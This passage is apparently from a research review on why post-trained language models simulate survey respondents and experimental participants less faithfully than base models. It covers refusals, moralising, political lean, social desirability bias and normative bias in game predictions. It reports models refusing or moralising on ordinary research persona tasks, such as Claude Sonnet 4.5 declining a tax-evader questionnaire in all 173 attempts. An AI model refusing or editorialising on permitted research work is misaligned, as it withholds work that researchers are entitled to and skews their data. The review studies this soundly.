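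Base and post-trained models also need different prompts to produce comparable answers, so some of the difference in tone could come from the added instructions. The figure for moralising is more reliable because both kinds of model were given the same text. A smaller concern is that GPT-4o is itself post-trained, which may affect what it classifies as extreme, but in the first study it agreed with human coders about as well as they agreed with each other.

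Two other limits are harder to overcome. Developers seldom publish their full alignment procedures, so the studies cannot show whether instruction tuning, refusal training or preference training caused a given change. The models studied also date from 2024 or earlier, and OpenAI and Anthropic do not release the base versions needed to test their models.

Nobody seems to have repeated either study on newer matched pairs, but related experiments have had similar results. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (Kumar, Vold and colleagues, 2026) followed Olmo 3 7B through its training stages on 1,652 requests for personal advice. A judging model classed 26.9% of the base model's replies as supportive and reassuring. The share was 70.2% after instruction tuning, 78.2% after DPO and 74.0% in the final version. On a related set of Reddit posts, it was 46.2% for human replies and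 between 91.3% and 99.8% for GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The models answered in their own voice, so these results describe the default behaviour that a persona prompt has to overcome.

*Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (Kang, Wright and colleagues, 2026) also compared base and post-trained models, using seven matched pairs that included Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. Each model continued real conversations as the human speaker. A model that has captured how people talk should assign a person's actual next message about the same probability as a message it wrote itself. The base models came close to this, but the post-trained models assigned high probabilities to their own messages and much lower ones to the human messages. As in Lyman and colleagues' work, only the post-trained models received instructions.

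Refusals have become rarer in some model families and more common in others. In *No for Some, Yes for Others*, Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025) gave 16 post-trained models harmless classification tasks along with one of 15 personas. When the task was to rate how offensive a text was, Llama 2 13B refused 87% of the time, Llama 3 8B 23% and Llama 3.2 3B 0.1%. Qwen2.5 hardly ever refused. Among Google's models, the refusal rate rose from 0.2% for Gemma 7B to 13% for Gemma 2 9B, though almost all of Gemma 2 9B's refusals disappeared when the prompt had no persona. Lyman and colleagues' studies include Llama 3 and Gemma 2, so the refusal rates they report shouldn't be applied to current models without a check.

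### Refusals as missing answers

The terms survey researchers use for skipped questions also fit refusals by models. Answers are "missing completely at random" if every answer has the same chance of being absent. They are "missing at random" if that chance depends only on known characteristics such as age, and "missing not at random" if it depends on the answer itself. According to *Can Large Language Models Revolutionize Survey Research?* (2026), whether an answer is missing in a real survey typically depends on both the answer and the respondent.

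Suppose 30 of 100 simulated respondents would express dislike of some group, but the model refuses to answer for 15 of them and answers for everyone else. The researcher then finds dislike in 15 of 85 answers, or 18% instead of 30%. Weighting by age or party cannot correct this, because the missing answers differ from the remaining ones within every age group and party.

Now suppose the refusals depend only on age. Dislike is the true opinion of 40% of 50 older personas and 20% of 50 younger ones. The model refuses to answer as half of the older personas, whatever their opinion. The raw result is 20 dislikes among 75 answers, or 27%. Weighting the older personas' answers to count for half the sample restores the true 30%.

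Lyman and colleagues' first study seems to be the harder case because post-trained models held back most when the opinion was negative. Refusals also depend on the persona. The 16 models that Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues tested refused, on average, 14.7% of the time with a Black persona and 4.2% with an able-bodied one.

Weighting needs at least some answers from each kind of persona, and sometimes a model gives none. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to complete a questionnaire as a tax accountant who helps clients evade taxes. In all 173 recorded attempts, it replied that it was not such an accountant. It answered all 18 questions under three other identities, so it was objecting to the role. Rerunning the prompt, the usual remedy for a failed call, would not have helped.

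Excluding questions that models refuse to answer can also remove sensitive topics from a comparison. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) compared models with respondents to the European Social Survey and excluded from its main analysis any question that at least one model refused completely. These included the two questions that people skipped most often. One asked for their position on the left-right scale, and the other asked how often women exaggerate claims of sexual harassment at work.

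Preregistered rules for handling unusable answers help only if they are strict enough. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) excluded answers that matched none of the options, did not replace them with estimated values, and required at least 10% of the simulated answers to each question to be valid. All its questions passed, but the rule would also have accepted a question with 90% of its answers unusable. Reporting the share of unusable answers for each question and each type of persona would be more informative.

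Moralising is harder to spot than refusal because the text may still look like an answer. In Lyman and colleagues' first study, one model praised a persona for appreciating people of Asian descent, warned against generalising, and suggested a better-worded compliment. Software that sorts free text into survey options could easily record this as a positive opinion, although the model never answered as the persona. Forcing the model to choose an option also hides the problem, because a model that would have refused must now pick something.

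A silicon sample with no refusals also differs from a human one. In *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* (2025), about 13% of the human respondents gave no substantive answer on each of eight policy questions from the 2020 ANES, while the simulated respondents always answered. The people who skipped questions were a distinct 16% of the sample. A simulation that always answers therefore assigns opinions to people who declined to give them.

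### An assistant playing a respondent

Some researchers attribute these reactions to the character that post-training gives a model. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, because predicting text requires predicting the people who write it or appear in it. Post-training then refines one of these characters, a helpful AI called the Assistant, and users mostly interact with it.

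If this is right, a persona prompt given to a chat model produces what Grief-Albert and colleagues describe as an Assistant persona simulating a demographic persona. The Assistant can step out of the role to comment, decline a part it finds objectionable, or play an unpleasant person too kindly. A base model has no Assistant in between, so it can write directly in the respondent's voice.

Kang and colleagues express a similar idea as a formula. Write u for an answer, c for the prompt and z for the kind of person speaking. Then, in simplified form,

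P(u | c) = Σ P(u | c, z) × P(z | c), summed over all kinds of speaker z.

A prompt that mentions only a 40-year-old Democrat fits many possible speakers, and the answers vary mainly because those speakers differ. Kang and colleagues argue that after post-training, the speaker's personality hardly depends on the prompt. The answers then come from roughly one speaker and vary only where that speaker is undecided.

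The most direct evidence for an Assistant behind the role comes from inside the models. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three open models answer questions in 275 roles and recorded the models' internal activity, a long list of numbers for each token. They averaged these numbers for each role, then subtracted the average over all fully played roles from the average for the model's default behaviour. The difference is a direction in the space of internal activity, from role-play towards the Assistant.

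They then pushed the activity along this direction while the models played 50 roles, such as lawyer and economist, which the models usually took on without giving up their identity as an AI. When Qwen 3 32B played an economist and had to say where it came from, it named Alibaba, its developer. After a moderate push away from the Assistant, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. A stronger push often made the models mystical and theatrical.

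The direction also has meaning in base models, where pushing towards the Assistant end produced more text about supportive professions such as therapist and consultant. This fits the claim that post-training selects a character that already existed. But Lu and colleagues tested the roles with questions about identity, such as "Who are you?", and a model that identifies itself as an AI may still report an economist's opinions accurately. It is still unknown whether pushing a model along this direction would bring its survey answers closer to people's.

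### Lower entropy as a simpler explanation

Grief-Albert and colleagues also mention a simpler possibility, that post-training reduces entropy without any structure at the level of personas. Training would then make likely answers more likely, as in the earlier formulas, and we would not need to suppose that the model is playing a persona.

Narrowing in its plainest form cannot explain the softened opinions. Suppose a base model gives a negative answer a probability of 80% because the prompt specifies dislike. Narrowing the distribution as in the earlier example, by squaring the probabilities and rescaling them, raises this to 94%. The post-trained models should therefore have followed the stated attitude more closely than the base models, but they followed it less closely. The advice experiment supports the same conclusion. All three judging models that Kumar and colleagues used found more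 reassurance after post-training, but only one found less diversity, so the content shifted even where the spread arguably did not.

But preference training can produce such a shift without an Assistant character. If raters prefer polite replies by one point and the penalty weight β is 0.5, training multiplies the polite answer's probability by 7.39 before rescaling, and the negative answer falls from 80% to 35%. The main alternative to the persona account is therefore that separate rewards act on each kind of reply.

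Several findings that seem to favour the persona account fit both accounts. Grief-Albert and colleagues found that post-trained models roughly doubled the differences between demographic groups, while base models shrank them to about 70% of their real size. They link the exaggeration to stereotyped role-play, but it can also arise without role-play. If 60% of one group and 40% of another agree with a statement, squaring each group's agree and disagree shares and rescaling them to total 100% gives 69% and 31% agreement, so the gap grows from 20 points to 38. Their post-trained models also stayed collapsed at a temperature of 1.5, but severe collapse would survive that temperature under either account.

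Removing the chat format would be a more telling test. Marks and colleagues report that post-trained models often write like base models when the text isn't formatted as a conversation with an assistant. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 continued a request for a poem about cats, given without chat formatting, as though it were part of a computer file. If an Assistant character causes the narrowing, a post-trained model that continues a plain interview transcript should show much of the base model's spread and negativity. The format should matter less if training has changed the probabilities of the answers themselves.

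The Assistant's preferences might still affect the result, because they sometimes influence text outside the Assistant's turns. Marks and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 complete a user's message in which a coin toss would decide between a harmless task and a harmful one. It wrote the outcome that led to the harmless task 88% of the time and the outcome that led to the harmful task 1% of the time. Across many versions of this test, its base model usually gave the two outcomes about equal probability.

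Researchers could also test the persona account by pushing a post-trained model away from the Assistant along the internal direction while it answers a survey, keeping the prompt and temperature fixed. If the account is right, commentary, softened opinions and narrow answers should all decrease together, and the answers should move closer to people's. If separate rewards cause these behaviors, there is no particular reason for one direction to control them all. An increase in spread alone would not show which account is right, since random disturbance could also cause it.

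For now, the case that models answer as an assistant playing a role is good where they openly speak as one, as in Lyman and colleagues' first study and the refusals of Claude Sonnet 4.5. It is weaker where models stay in character but still give narrow answers. *The Chameleon's Limit* (2026), a study of models given many different personas, calls alignment a plausible but unproven contributor to the similarity of their answers, and found that further training in playing personas did not undo this similarity. Post-trained models also give narrow answers when they have no role to play, such as repeatedly picking the same number when asked for a random one. The Assistant's own preference for that number could explain this, but an account that broad is hard to test.

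## Which political and socially approved answers post-training favours

A model has a default lean if its answers to political questions consistently favour one side when it has no assigned persona. Most studies of political bias in language models measure this lean. A silicon sample depends more on how accurately the model answers as a given person, and a model with a strong default lean could in principle still answer accurately as a Republican pensioner. The default lean matters to survey researchers to the extent that it carries over into persona answers.

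### How a default lean carries over

Suppose 80% of Democrats and 30% of Republicans favour a policy, and post-training has tripled the odds of the favourable answer for every persona. Then 92% of the simulated Democrats and 56% of the simulated Republicans are in favour. Support is overstated in both groups, but more so among Republicans, who are further from the model's default. In a sample with equal numbers of each, support rises from 55% to 74%.

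Narrowing produces a different pattern. Squaring the shares and rescaling them gives 94% and 16%, which overstates support in the first group and understates it in the second, so total support hardly changes. A researcher with human answers from several groups can therefore check which problem a silicon sample has.

GPT-4.1-mini's answers fit the pattern of a political lean carried over into the personas it simulates. *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* found that its answers on racial diversity, refugees and income inequality were more progressive than those of ANES respondents in every subgroup, including every party and ideology. The study drew each persona's attributes independently, so its simulated Republicans had the same mix of ideologies as the whole sample. This would move simulated Republicans to the left but simulated Democrats to the right, so it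 cannot explain why both were more progressive than their human counterparts.

Personas still override much of the model's default. In the same study, the average Jensen–Shannon divergence from the human answers (another measure of distance, from 0 to 1) was 0.090 with full profiles and 0.265 with none. It was 0.186 when the profiles left out party and ideology, so the model relies much more on its default without these two details.

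A persona prompt can also bring a model's ratings closer to human ratings without capturing how the group differs from others. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) had models rate texts for offensiveness, intimacy and politeness as members of various groups. The prompts shifted all the ratings in a direction that had no reliable link to the group. On offensiveness, base models' ratings tended to fall towards the human ratings, while instruction-tuned models' ratings tended to rise away from them. The models' politeness ratings had started too low, so an upward shift improved the match.

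### OpinionQA and the first models trained on feedback

The best-known early evidence that post-training changes a model's politics is *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* by Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023). They built OpinionQA, a dataset of 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 Pew surveys, and compared nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs with 60 groups of Americans. With no persona in the prompt, they recorded the probability each model gave each answer letter. To score similarity, they divided the Wasserstein distance between the two sets of answers by its largest possible value, subtracted the result from 1, and averaged over the questions, so identical answers score 1.

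| Similarity to | davinci (OpenAI, base) | text-davinci-003 (OpenAI, tuned) | j1-grande (AI21, base) | j1-grande-v2-beta (AI21, tuned) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative people | 0.772 | 0.661 | 0.805 | 0.778 |
| Moderates | 0.792 | 0.705 | 0.810 | 0.804 |
| Liberals | 0.774 | 0.721 | 0.786 | 0.788 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 | 0.825 | 0.813 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 | 0.794 | 0.790 |

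OpenAI's tuned model, text-davinci-003, was closest to liberals and people with high incomes, but it matched both groups less well than the base model had. It ended up closest to liberals because tuning reduced its match with them less than its match with other groups. On most questions it put more than 99% of its probability on one option, including approval of Joe Biden. Santurkar and colleagues call this a caricature of liberal opinion. Tuning changed AI21's model much less. The lean also varied by topic, and on religion text-davinci-003 was closest to conservatives.

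Santurkar and colleagues then tried to steer the models towards 22 groups on 500 contentious questions. They identified the group through an answer to an earlier survey question, a short biography or an instruction to pretend to be a member, and for each question counted only the method that worked best. Even with this generous rule, most models improved by about the same amount for every group, so the groups they had represented worst were still represented less well than the others.

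Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that a model that picks each answer about equally often seems closest to the group whose answers are most evenly divided. This artefact may partly explain why the base models seem close to moderates and people with low incomes. If so, some of the apparent move from one group to another after post-training is just a move away from picking each answer equally often.

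### Where the lean arises

Santurkar and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning from human feedback skews a model towards liberal opinions. Later work on models with public training data traces this lean to earlier stages of training. For *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025), Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues sampled documents from several stages of Olmo 3 7B's training and used language models to classify them. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by 1.8 to 1 in the pretraining data, 6.3 to 1 in the instruction-tuning data and 4.5 to 1 in the DPO data. Political documents of either kind made up 5.4% of the pretraining data and about 2.5% of the data used after pretraining.

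They also tested the model at each stage on 239 statements from European voting-advice websites, such as whether childcare should be free. Each statement had 72 versions, some negated or reversed, and the model answered each version 30 times. On the eight policy issues, the base model already leaned the same way as the later versions, for example towards more social welfare and environmental protection and against restrictive migration policy, and only the strength of the stances changed. The documents showed the same pattern. Compared with the pretraining data, their stance was stronger in the instruction-tuning data on five of the eight issues and in the DPO data on three.

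This is good evidence that preference training did not create the lean in Olmo 3. It is weaker evidence of how much each stage added. Base models answer such questions inconsistently, which pulls their measured stance towards zero, so part of the later increase may come from the model learning to answer the question at all. Ceron and colleagues also report correlations of 0.91 to 0.96 between the stances in Olmo 3's training data and the model's own. But the data lean the same way at every stage, so we cannot tell from these correlations which stage the model learned from.

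Two other studies point towards pretraining as the source of models' political answers. In *PoliticsBench*, Khetan and Khetan (2026) scored models from −100 (right) to 100 (left). A base version of Qwen scored 25.7 and the instruction-tuned version scored 26.1. In *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?*, Xu, Santosh and colleagues (2025) asked eight post-trained models about 32 US Supreme Court cases. The answers matched pretraining documents about those cases more closely than they matched public opinion, and Xu and colleagues found no significant link with the post-training data. For most of the models, though, they had to use a public collection that only approximates the real training data.

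OpenAI's early result also fits this account. If a base model prefers the left-leaning answer by 60 to 40, strong narrowing can make it choose that answer almost every time, even if none of the raters are liberal. For example, raising both shares to the twelfth power and rescaling them gives the left-leaning answer 99%. Preference training therefore probably strengthened an existing lean, although raters and developers can add to it or counteract it.

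### Whose preferences the raters supply

Santurkar and colleagues noticed that the groups whose opinions were closest to those of OpenAI's tuned models resembled the raters OpenAI had described for its InstructGPT model. Many of these raters were young and had a college degree, and almost none were 65 or older, an age group that all nine models represented poorly. The resemblance is only suggestive, because OpenAI had not disclosed who rated replies for the models it sold.

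D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026), in *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?*, argue that RLHF is partly a survey and should meet a survey's standards. A pollster defines a population, draws a sample from it and checks that the questions measure what they should. D'Alonzo and colleagues find that current RLHF falls short in defining the population, in validity, and in how it combines and interprets the answers. They also describe it as content moderation, because developers tell raters in advance what counts as a good reply and then filter out or merge disagreements. The preferences the model learns are therefore partly the developer's, whoever the raters are.

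Training can turn a small majority among raters into near unanimity in the model's replies. Suppose 60% of raters prefer reply A to reply B. The usual reward model gives A a lead equal to the logarithm of the odds, log(60/40) ≈ 0.41. With the penalty weight β at 0.1, the optimal model multiplies the starting ratio of A to B by e^(lead/β), or about 58, so two replies that started out equally likely end up at 98% and 2%. A representative panel of raters could change which reply wins, but in this example the model would reproduce the panel's split only if β were 1.

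The choice of raters has some effect in experiments. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) trained models on feedback from different groups. Models trained on women's ratings were less toxic than those trained on men's, and models trained on liberals' ratings scored higher for emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives'. Effects on one of these qualities did not carry over to the other, so the results give no reason to expect that using liberal raters for chat replies would change a model's opinion on, say, taxes.

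Many ratings may not express stable preferences. When Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed the most inconsistent raters from existing data in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, the majority's verdict on whether a reply was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Where another language model does the rating, as for some of Olmo 3's preference data, there is no population of human raters to define.

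### Differences between developers

PoliticsBench places models in 20 situations, such as a union drive at work, and asks what they would think, feel and do as the pressure to take a side grows. Three judge models score the replies on ten traits, five liberal and five conservative. The table shows the results beside scores from Anthropic's 2025 test of even-handedness, which Fortune (2025) reported for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Llama 4. The two tests may have used different versions of the models.

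| Model family | Lean, −100 (right) to 100 (left) (Khetan and Khetan) | Even-handedness (Anthropic's test) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 38.6 | 66% |
| DeepSeek | 37.3 | – |
| GPT | 29.1 | 89% |
| Gemini | 28.4 | 97% |
| Qwen, instruction-tuned | 26.1 | – |
| Claude | 24.8 | 94% |
| Grok | −7.8 | 96% |

A deliberately balanced reply scored 15.5 when Khetan and Khetan gave it to the judges, so zero on this scale is not neutral. Claude's answers are about 9 points to the left of that reply and Llama's about 23. Grok's average is not significantly different from zero because its score varied so much between situations. Khetan and Khetan put the average at −22.7 elsewhere in the paper. Ceron and colleagues found very similar stances in four pretraining collections, so Grok's position probably comes more from what its developer did after pretraining than from web text.

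Anthropic's test instead gives a model paired requests from opposing sides and checks whether both get equally good help. In Anthropic's example, a model would score poorly if it defended one position at length and the other in a single sentence. In 2026 Anthropic reported scores of 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6. Gemini had the highest score in the 2025 test but still leaned left in PoliticsBench, so a model can give even-handed help and still have a political lean.

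The scores also depend on the grader. In Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, Claude and a GPT model graded some of the same pairs differently, apparently because Claude gave more weight to equal depth and presentation. According to Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025), Anthropic acknowledged that there is no agreed definition of political bias and no agreed way to measure it.

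### Models trained to withhold opinions

Developers now try to stop models from volunteering political opinions. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) lists five kinds of bias, including "personal political expression", where the model presents a political opinion as its own. On about 500 test questions, GPT-5's bias scores were roughly 30% lower than those of earlier models. Fortune reports that Anthropic trained Claude not to imply that one ideology is superior and instructs it to avoid giving unsolicited political opinions.

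A survey question with no persona asks the model for its own opinion, which this training discourages. The model can decline or describe both sides if the format allows it, and it may choose the middle option if it has to pick one. Suppose a model would otherwise answer 50% in favour, 20% neither and 30% opposed. If half of the answers that take a side move to the middle, the split becomes 25%, 60% and 15%. The ratio of support to opposition is the same, but the public now appears largely indifferent. A lower bias score is therefore not evidence that the answers match public opinion more closely.

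Persona answers should be less affected, since OpenAI objects to opinions the model presents as its own but accepts those it attributes to others. Anthropic also wants Claude to be able to state opposing views in terms their supporters would recognise, which might help it play a respondent. The developers' evaluations don't test this. Anthropic's neutrality instructions also appear in the system prompt, the text that precedes every conversation on Claude.ai. Researchers who call the model from a program normally write their own system prompt, so results from the chat website may not apply to their studies.

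### Socially desirable answers

People in surveys tend to give answers that make them look good, which researchers call social desirability bias, and models do something similar. *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* measured this in models with ten ANES questions and 5,441 personas, and tried to reduce it by changing the prompt. The researchers identified a socially approved side for nine of the questions, such as increased spending for the question on government help with paying for health insurance. The desirability gap is how much further the model's answers tilt towards that side than people's do, on a scale from −1 to 1. With the original wording, the average gap was 0.22 for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.12 for Llama 3.1 70B and 0.19 for GPT-4.1-mini.

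Llama 3.1 70B's average gap is misleadingly low because the model chose answers at both extremes more often than people did, so gaps in opposite directions partly cancelled out. The table therefore ignores the direction of each gap and shows how the average size changed with each prompt. A dagger marks changes that were consistent enough across the questions for the 95% interval to exclude zero.

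| Prompt | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording (size of gap) | 0.314 | 0.178 | 0.198 |
| Third person and more neutral wording | −0.065† | +0.043 | −0.050 |
| Third person only | −0.064† | +0.029 | −0.043† |
| Reversed question (six questions) | +0.012 | +0.157 | +0.114 |
| Instruction to value logic and evidence | −0.051 | −0.018 | +0.042† |
| Assurance that nobody will judge the answers | −0.043 | +0.020 | +0.065† |

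The third-person prompt, which asks how "this respondent" would answer instead of asking for the model's own view, was the most reliable remedy and worked for two of the three models. The version with more neutral wording reduced GPT-4.1-mini's gap on racial diversity by 0.16, from 0.43 to 0.27. With the same rewording, Llama 3.1 70B gave more extreme answers on some questions.

Asking for sincerity, a standard technique with human respondents, made GPT-4.1-mini's answers worse. This may be because mentioning honesty and judgment makes the prompt look more like an evaluation, but the study did not test this. Reversing a question failed partly because the reversed version was sometimes about something else. For example, a question about a man working while a woman looks after the home was reversed into one about both partners sharing both tasks.

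Social desirability is hard to separate from political lean here, because the approved answer was also the more left-leaning one on all nine questions. The question on drug addiction is a cleaner test, since left and right differ only a little on it, and GPT-4.1-mini still had a gap of 0.30. On gender roles, the other question with little political division, the model's gap was slightly negative. All three models had been through post-training, so the study can't show that post-training caused the bias. Lyman and colleagues' matched pairs make that cause more plausible, because post-training made descriptions of the parties more positive in them.

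The rewording also worked on only some questions. With GPT-4.1-mini, it helped or failed on mostly the same questions in the 2020 and 2024 ANES. The researchers also tried it on ten World Values Survey questions in the Netherlands, Germany and Great Britain. In all three countries, it reduced both the desirability gap and the overall distance from people's answers on only two questions where the model had started too favourable to the approved side. One was about strong leaders and the other about the environment versus the economy.

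## Predicting choices in behavioural experiments

Behavioural experiments record what people do, such as which key they press or whether they accept an offer. One participant often makes dozens of choices in a row, so researchers can test a model's predictions of each choice as well as of the totals. Two large studies from 2026 used such records to compare base and post-trained models. Both found that post-training makes models worse at predicting most of this behaviour, but they disagree about simple one-off choices.

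### Psych-201 and the probability of each response

In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) introduced Psych-201, a collection of transcripts from hundreds of psychology experiments. It contains 25.9 million responses from 208,021 participants. Each transcript covers one person's whole session in plain text, including the instructions, what the person saw and every response. In one experiment, participants pressed E if a string of letters was an English word and R if it wasn't. One participant correctly pressed R for "bunkpunk", then mistakenly pressed R for "seaplane".

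To score well on that transcript, a model has to give the mistake a reasonable probability. For each response, Binz and colleagues computed the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what the person did, given the session so far. The result is 0.01 for a response with a probability of 99%, 0.69 for one with 50%, and 4.6 for one with 1%. The average of these values is the negative log-likelihood, and lower is better. Pretraining minimises the same quantity on ordinary text.

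Base models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3 families predicted choices better than their post-trained versions in almost every comparison. Averaged over the experiments, the gap in Cohen's d (the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores) was 0.11 for instruction tuning, 0.14 for reasoning training and 0.07 for training that lets a model process images.

These effects are small, since by convention even a d of 0.2 counts as small. If the scores are normally distributed, a d of 0.11 means that a random score from the base model is better than a random score from the tuned one 53% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. The tuned model predicts worse in nearly every pair, which is strong evidence that the effect is real, but a researcher who switches to a base model can expect only slightly better predictions. Even the best model in the study,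 Qwen2.5 72B, had an average log loss of 1.557, which means it gave a typical response a probability of about 21%.

The gap grew with each generation of the one model family that Binz and colleagues followed over time. For instruction-tuned models, it was 0.02 in Qwen2, 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. The base models improved over the same period, so the wider gap doesn't necessarily mean that the tuned models got worse at predicting people. All these models come from one developer, and other developers' training may have changed differently.

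Post-training worsened predictions most in experiments on language and reasoning. Binz and colleagues suggest that base models do well in language experiments because they are models of human language, and in reasoning experiments because they have learned people's shortcuts and biases, which training for correct answers then overwrites. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it.

### Whether narrower answers explain the loss

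Likelihood heavily penalises overconfident predictions, and post-training narrows the spread of answers, so the narrowing could explain the whole loss. To check this, Binz and colleagues also measured accuracy on experiments with a fixed set of choices. If post-training had only raised the probability of the response a model already ranked first, accuracy should have stayed the same or risen. It fell in all three model families, so post-training must also have changed which response the models ranked first, as it did when they picked random numbers.

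The study also bears on the idea that a chat model answers in the role of an Assistant. The main results come from plain transcripts without chat formatting, which should make the Assistant less prominent. Adding each model's usual chat format made the instruction-tuned models predict people less well, most of all in the Qwen3 family, as the persona account predicts. But even without the format, the tuned models did worse than the base models, so either the Assistant persists outside conversations or post-training has changed the probabilities in some other way.

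### Persona prompts for individuals

Binz and colleagues used the details that Psych-201 includes about many of its participants to test whether a persona prompt helps predict a particular person's choices. Before the transcript, they put a short interview about the participant's age, gender, nationality, education, clinical diagnoses and questionnaire results, where available. The benefit was negligible (d between −0.02 and 0.02) and no greater for base models than for tuned ones. It stayed close to zero even in developmental studies, where age is known to affect behaviour.

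One reason may be that the model also reads the person's earlier responses in the session. Twenty choices between gambles probably reveal more about someone's attitude to risk than their age and education do. The details also didn't include party or ideology, which accounted for most of the accuracy when Argyle and colleagues predicted votes. The result is good evidence against using demographic personas to predict how individuals behave in laboratory tasks, but weaker evidence about political surveys. *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* (Gupta, 2026) reports on a study in which digital twins, which are simulations of specific people, did not yet replicate those people's views.

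Personas can still improve a whole sample, because they make the simulated participants differ from each other. Wong and Maier, in *Human vs. Large Language Model-Based Sampling*, reran studies from Many Labs 2, a large project that repeated published psychology experiments with new participants. In their pilot results, personas that included personality traits made the variance of the answers 2.4 times larger. Personas also raised the share of simulated studies that matched the human replication in direction and statistical significance from 7.7% to 37.5%, though most still did not match.

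### Training on human choices

Post-training can also improve predictions if the training data consist of human behaviour. Centaur is a language model trained on Psych-101, the smaller predecessor of Psych-201. When Binz and colleagues tested it on tasks outside that training set, it gained an average of 0.28 in d, about twice what other models had lost from reasoning training. The standard error was 0.10, so the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.5.

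*Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (Kolluri, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result from 2.9 million responses by 400,491 participants in 210 experiments. Training models on these individual responses made their simulations more accurate, including for studies they had not seen. Unlike ordinary instruction sets, these datasets show the model the different ways that many people behaved.

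### Repeated games and one-off choices

The other large comparison is *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026). It tested 120 pairs of base and post-trained models on 10,050 human decisions from four kinds of game, in which people bargain, bluff and retaliate.

- Bargaining: two players take turns proposing how to split a sum of money that loses value each round, and the other accepts or refuses.
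- Persuasion: a seller who profits from every sale describes a product of high or low quality, and a buyer decides whether to believe the description, over 20 rounds.
- Negotiation: a buyer and a seller exchange price offers, and either can leave to trade with somebody else.
- Repeated matrix games: two players choose between two actions at the same time for 10 rounds, with payoffs that depend on both choices. One of these games was the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither does.

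For each decision, Shapira and colleagues gave the model the rules and history of the game and recorded the probability it assigned to each permitted choice. They scored each model by the correlation between these probabilities and people's choices, then compared the scores within pairs of one base model and one post-trained model. They excluded comparisons where either model put less than 80% of its probability on permitted choices, or where neither model reached a correlation of 0.3. The base model had the higher correlation in 213 of the remaining 235 comparisons, and the post-trained model in 22.

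The filters raise that ratio, but base models still led clearly, by 380 to 100, when all 480 comparisons were included. The count also overstates how much independent evidence there is, because 32 of the 120 pairs are Qwen models and a few models appear in two pairs. But base models also led in the other large families, by 28 to 2 for Gemma and 17 to 0 for Llama.

Unlike in Psych-201, the differences within a pair were often large. In bargaining, the predictions of the base version of Llama 3.1 70B had a correlation of 0.39 with people's decisions, while those of the post-trained version had a correlation of −0.27, so it tended to predict acceptance where people refused. But none of the models predicted people very well. Only four pairs included a model that reached a correlation of 0.5 in any game, and all four did so in the matrix games.

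Prompt format may explain some of the base models' lead, but it cannot explain all of it. In the main comparison, where base models received plain text and post-trained models received their usual chat format, base models won 9.7 times as often. They won 5.0 times as often when both received plain text and 5.3 times as often when both received the chat format. Shapira and colleagues also tried ten prompts for the bargaining and negotiation games, including ones that asked the model to predict a participant's decision or to act selfishly. Base models won 959 of the 1,003 comparisons with these prompts.

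Base models needed a prompt that ended in an unfinished line of structured data, with only the decision left to fill in. When the prompt ended in ordinary words such as "Answer:", the total probability they gave to permitted choices fell from about 90% to below 10%.

Post-trained models did better when there was no history to take into account. The table shows the number of pairs in which each kind of model had the higher correlation. The lotteries were 1,001 choices between two gambles, such as a 60% chance of $10 (otherwise $2) and an 80% chance of $7 (otherwise $1).

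| Decisions | Base model ahead | Post-trained model ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining, first round | 32 | 61 |
| Bargaining, later rounds | 82 | 4 |
| Negotiation, first round | 33 | 39 |
| Negotiation, later rounds | 56 | 1 |
| Persuasion, first round | 23 | 30 |
| Persuasion, later rounds | 31 | 8 |
| Matrix games played once | 14 | 57 |
| Matrix games played repeatedly | 81 | 13 |
| Lotteries | 28 | 62 |

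In the first rounds of negotiation and persuasion, the post-trained models' lead is small enough that it could be due to chance. The reversal is much clearer in bargaining and in the matrix games.

### Approved behaviour and actual behaviour

Shapira and colleagues explain this pattern as a normative bias, a tendency to predict how people should act rather than how they do act. Raters reward replies that seem cooperative, fair and appropriate, so preference training moves a model's predictions towards behaviour that people approve of. This does little harm to accuracy where people mostly follow the norm, but the predictions are less accurate in long games, where people often retaliate.

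The one-off matrix games can be used to check this. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing only their own strategy, and game theorists often treat it as the rational way to play. People's choices in these games correlated with the equilibrium at 0.62. The post-trained models' predictions correlated with it at 0.41 on average, compared with 0.28 for the base models. Nor did post-training simply make the models forget what they knew about people, since the post-trained models succeeded elsewhere.

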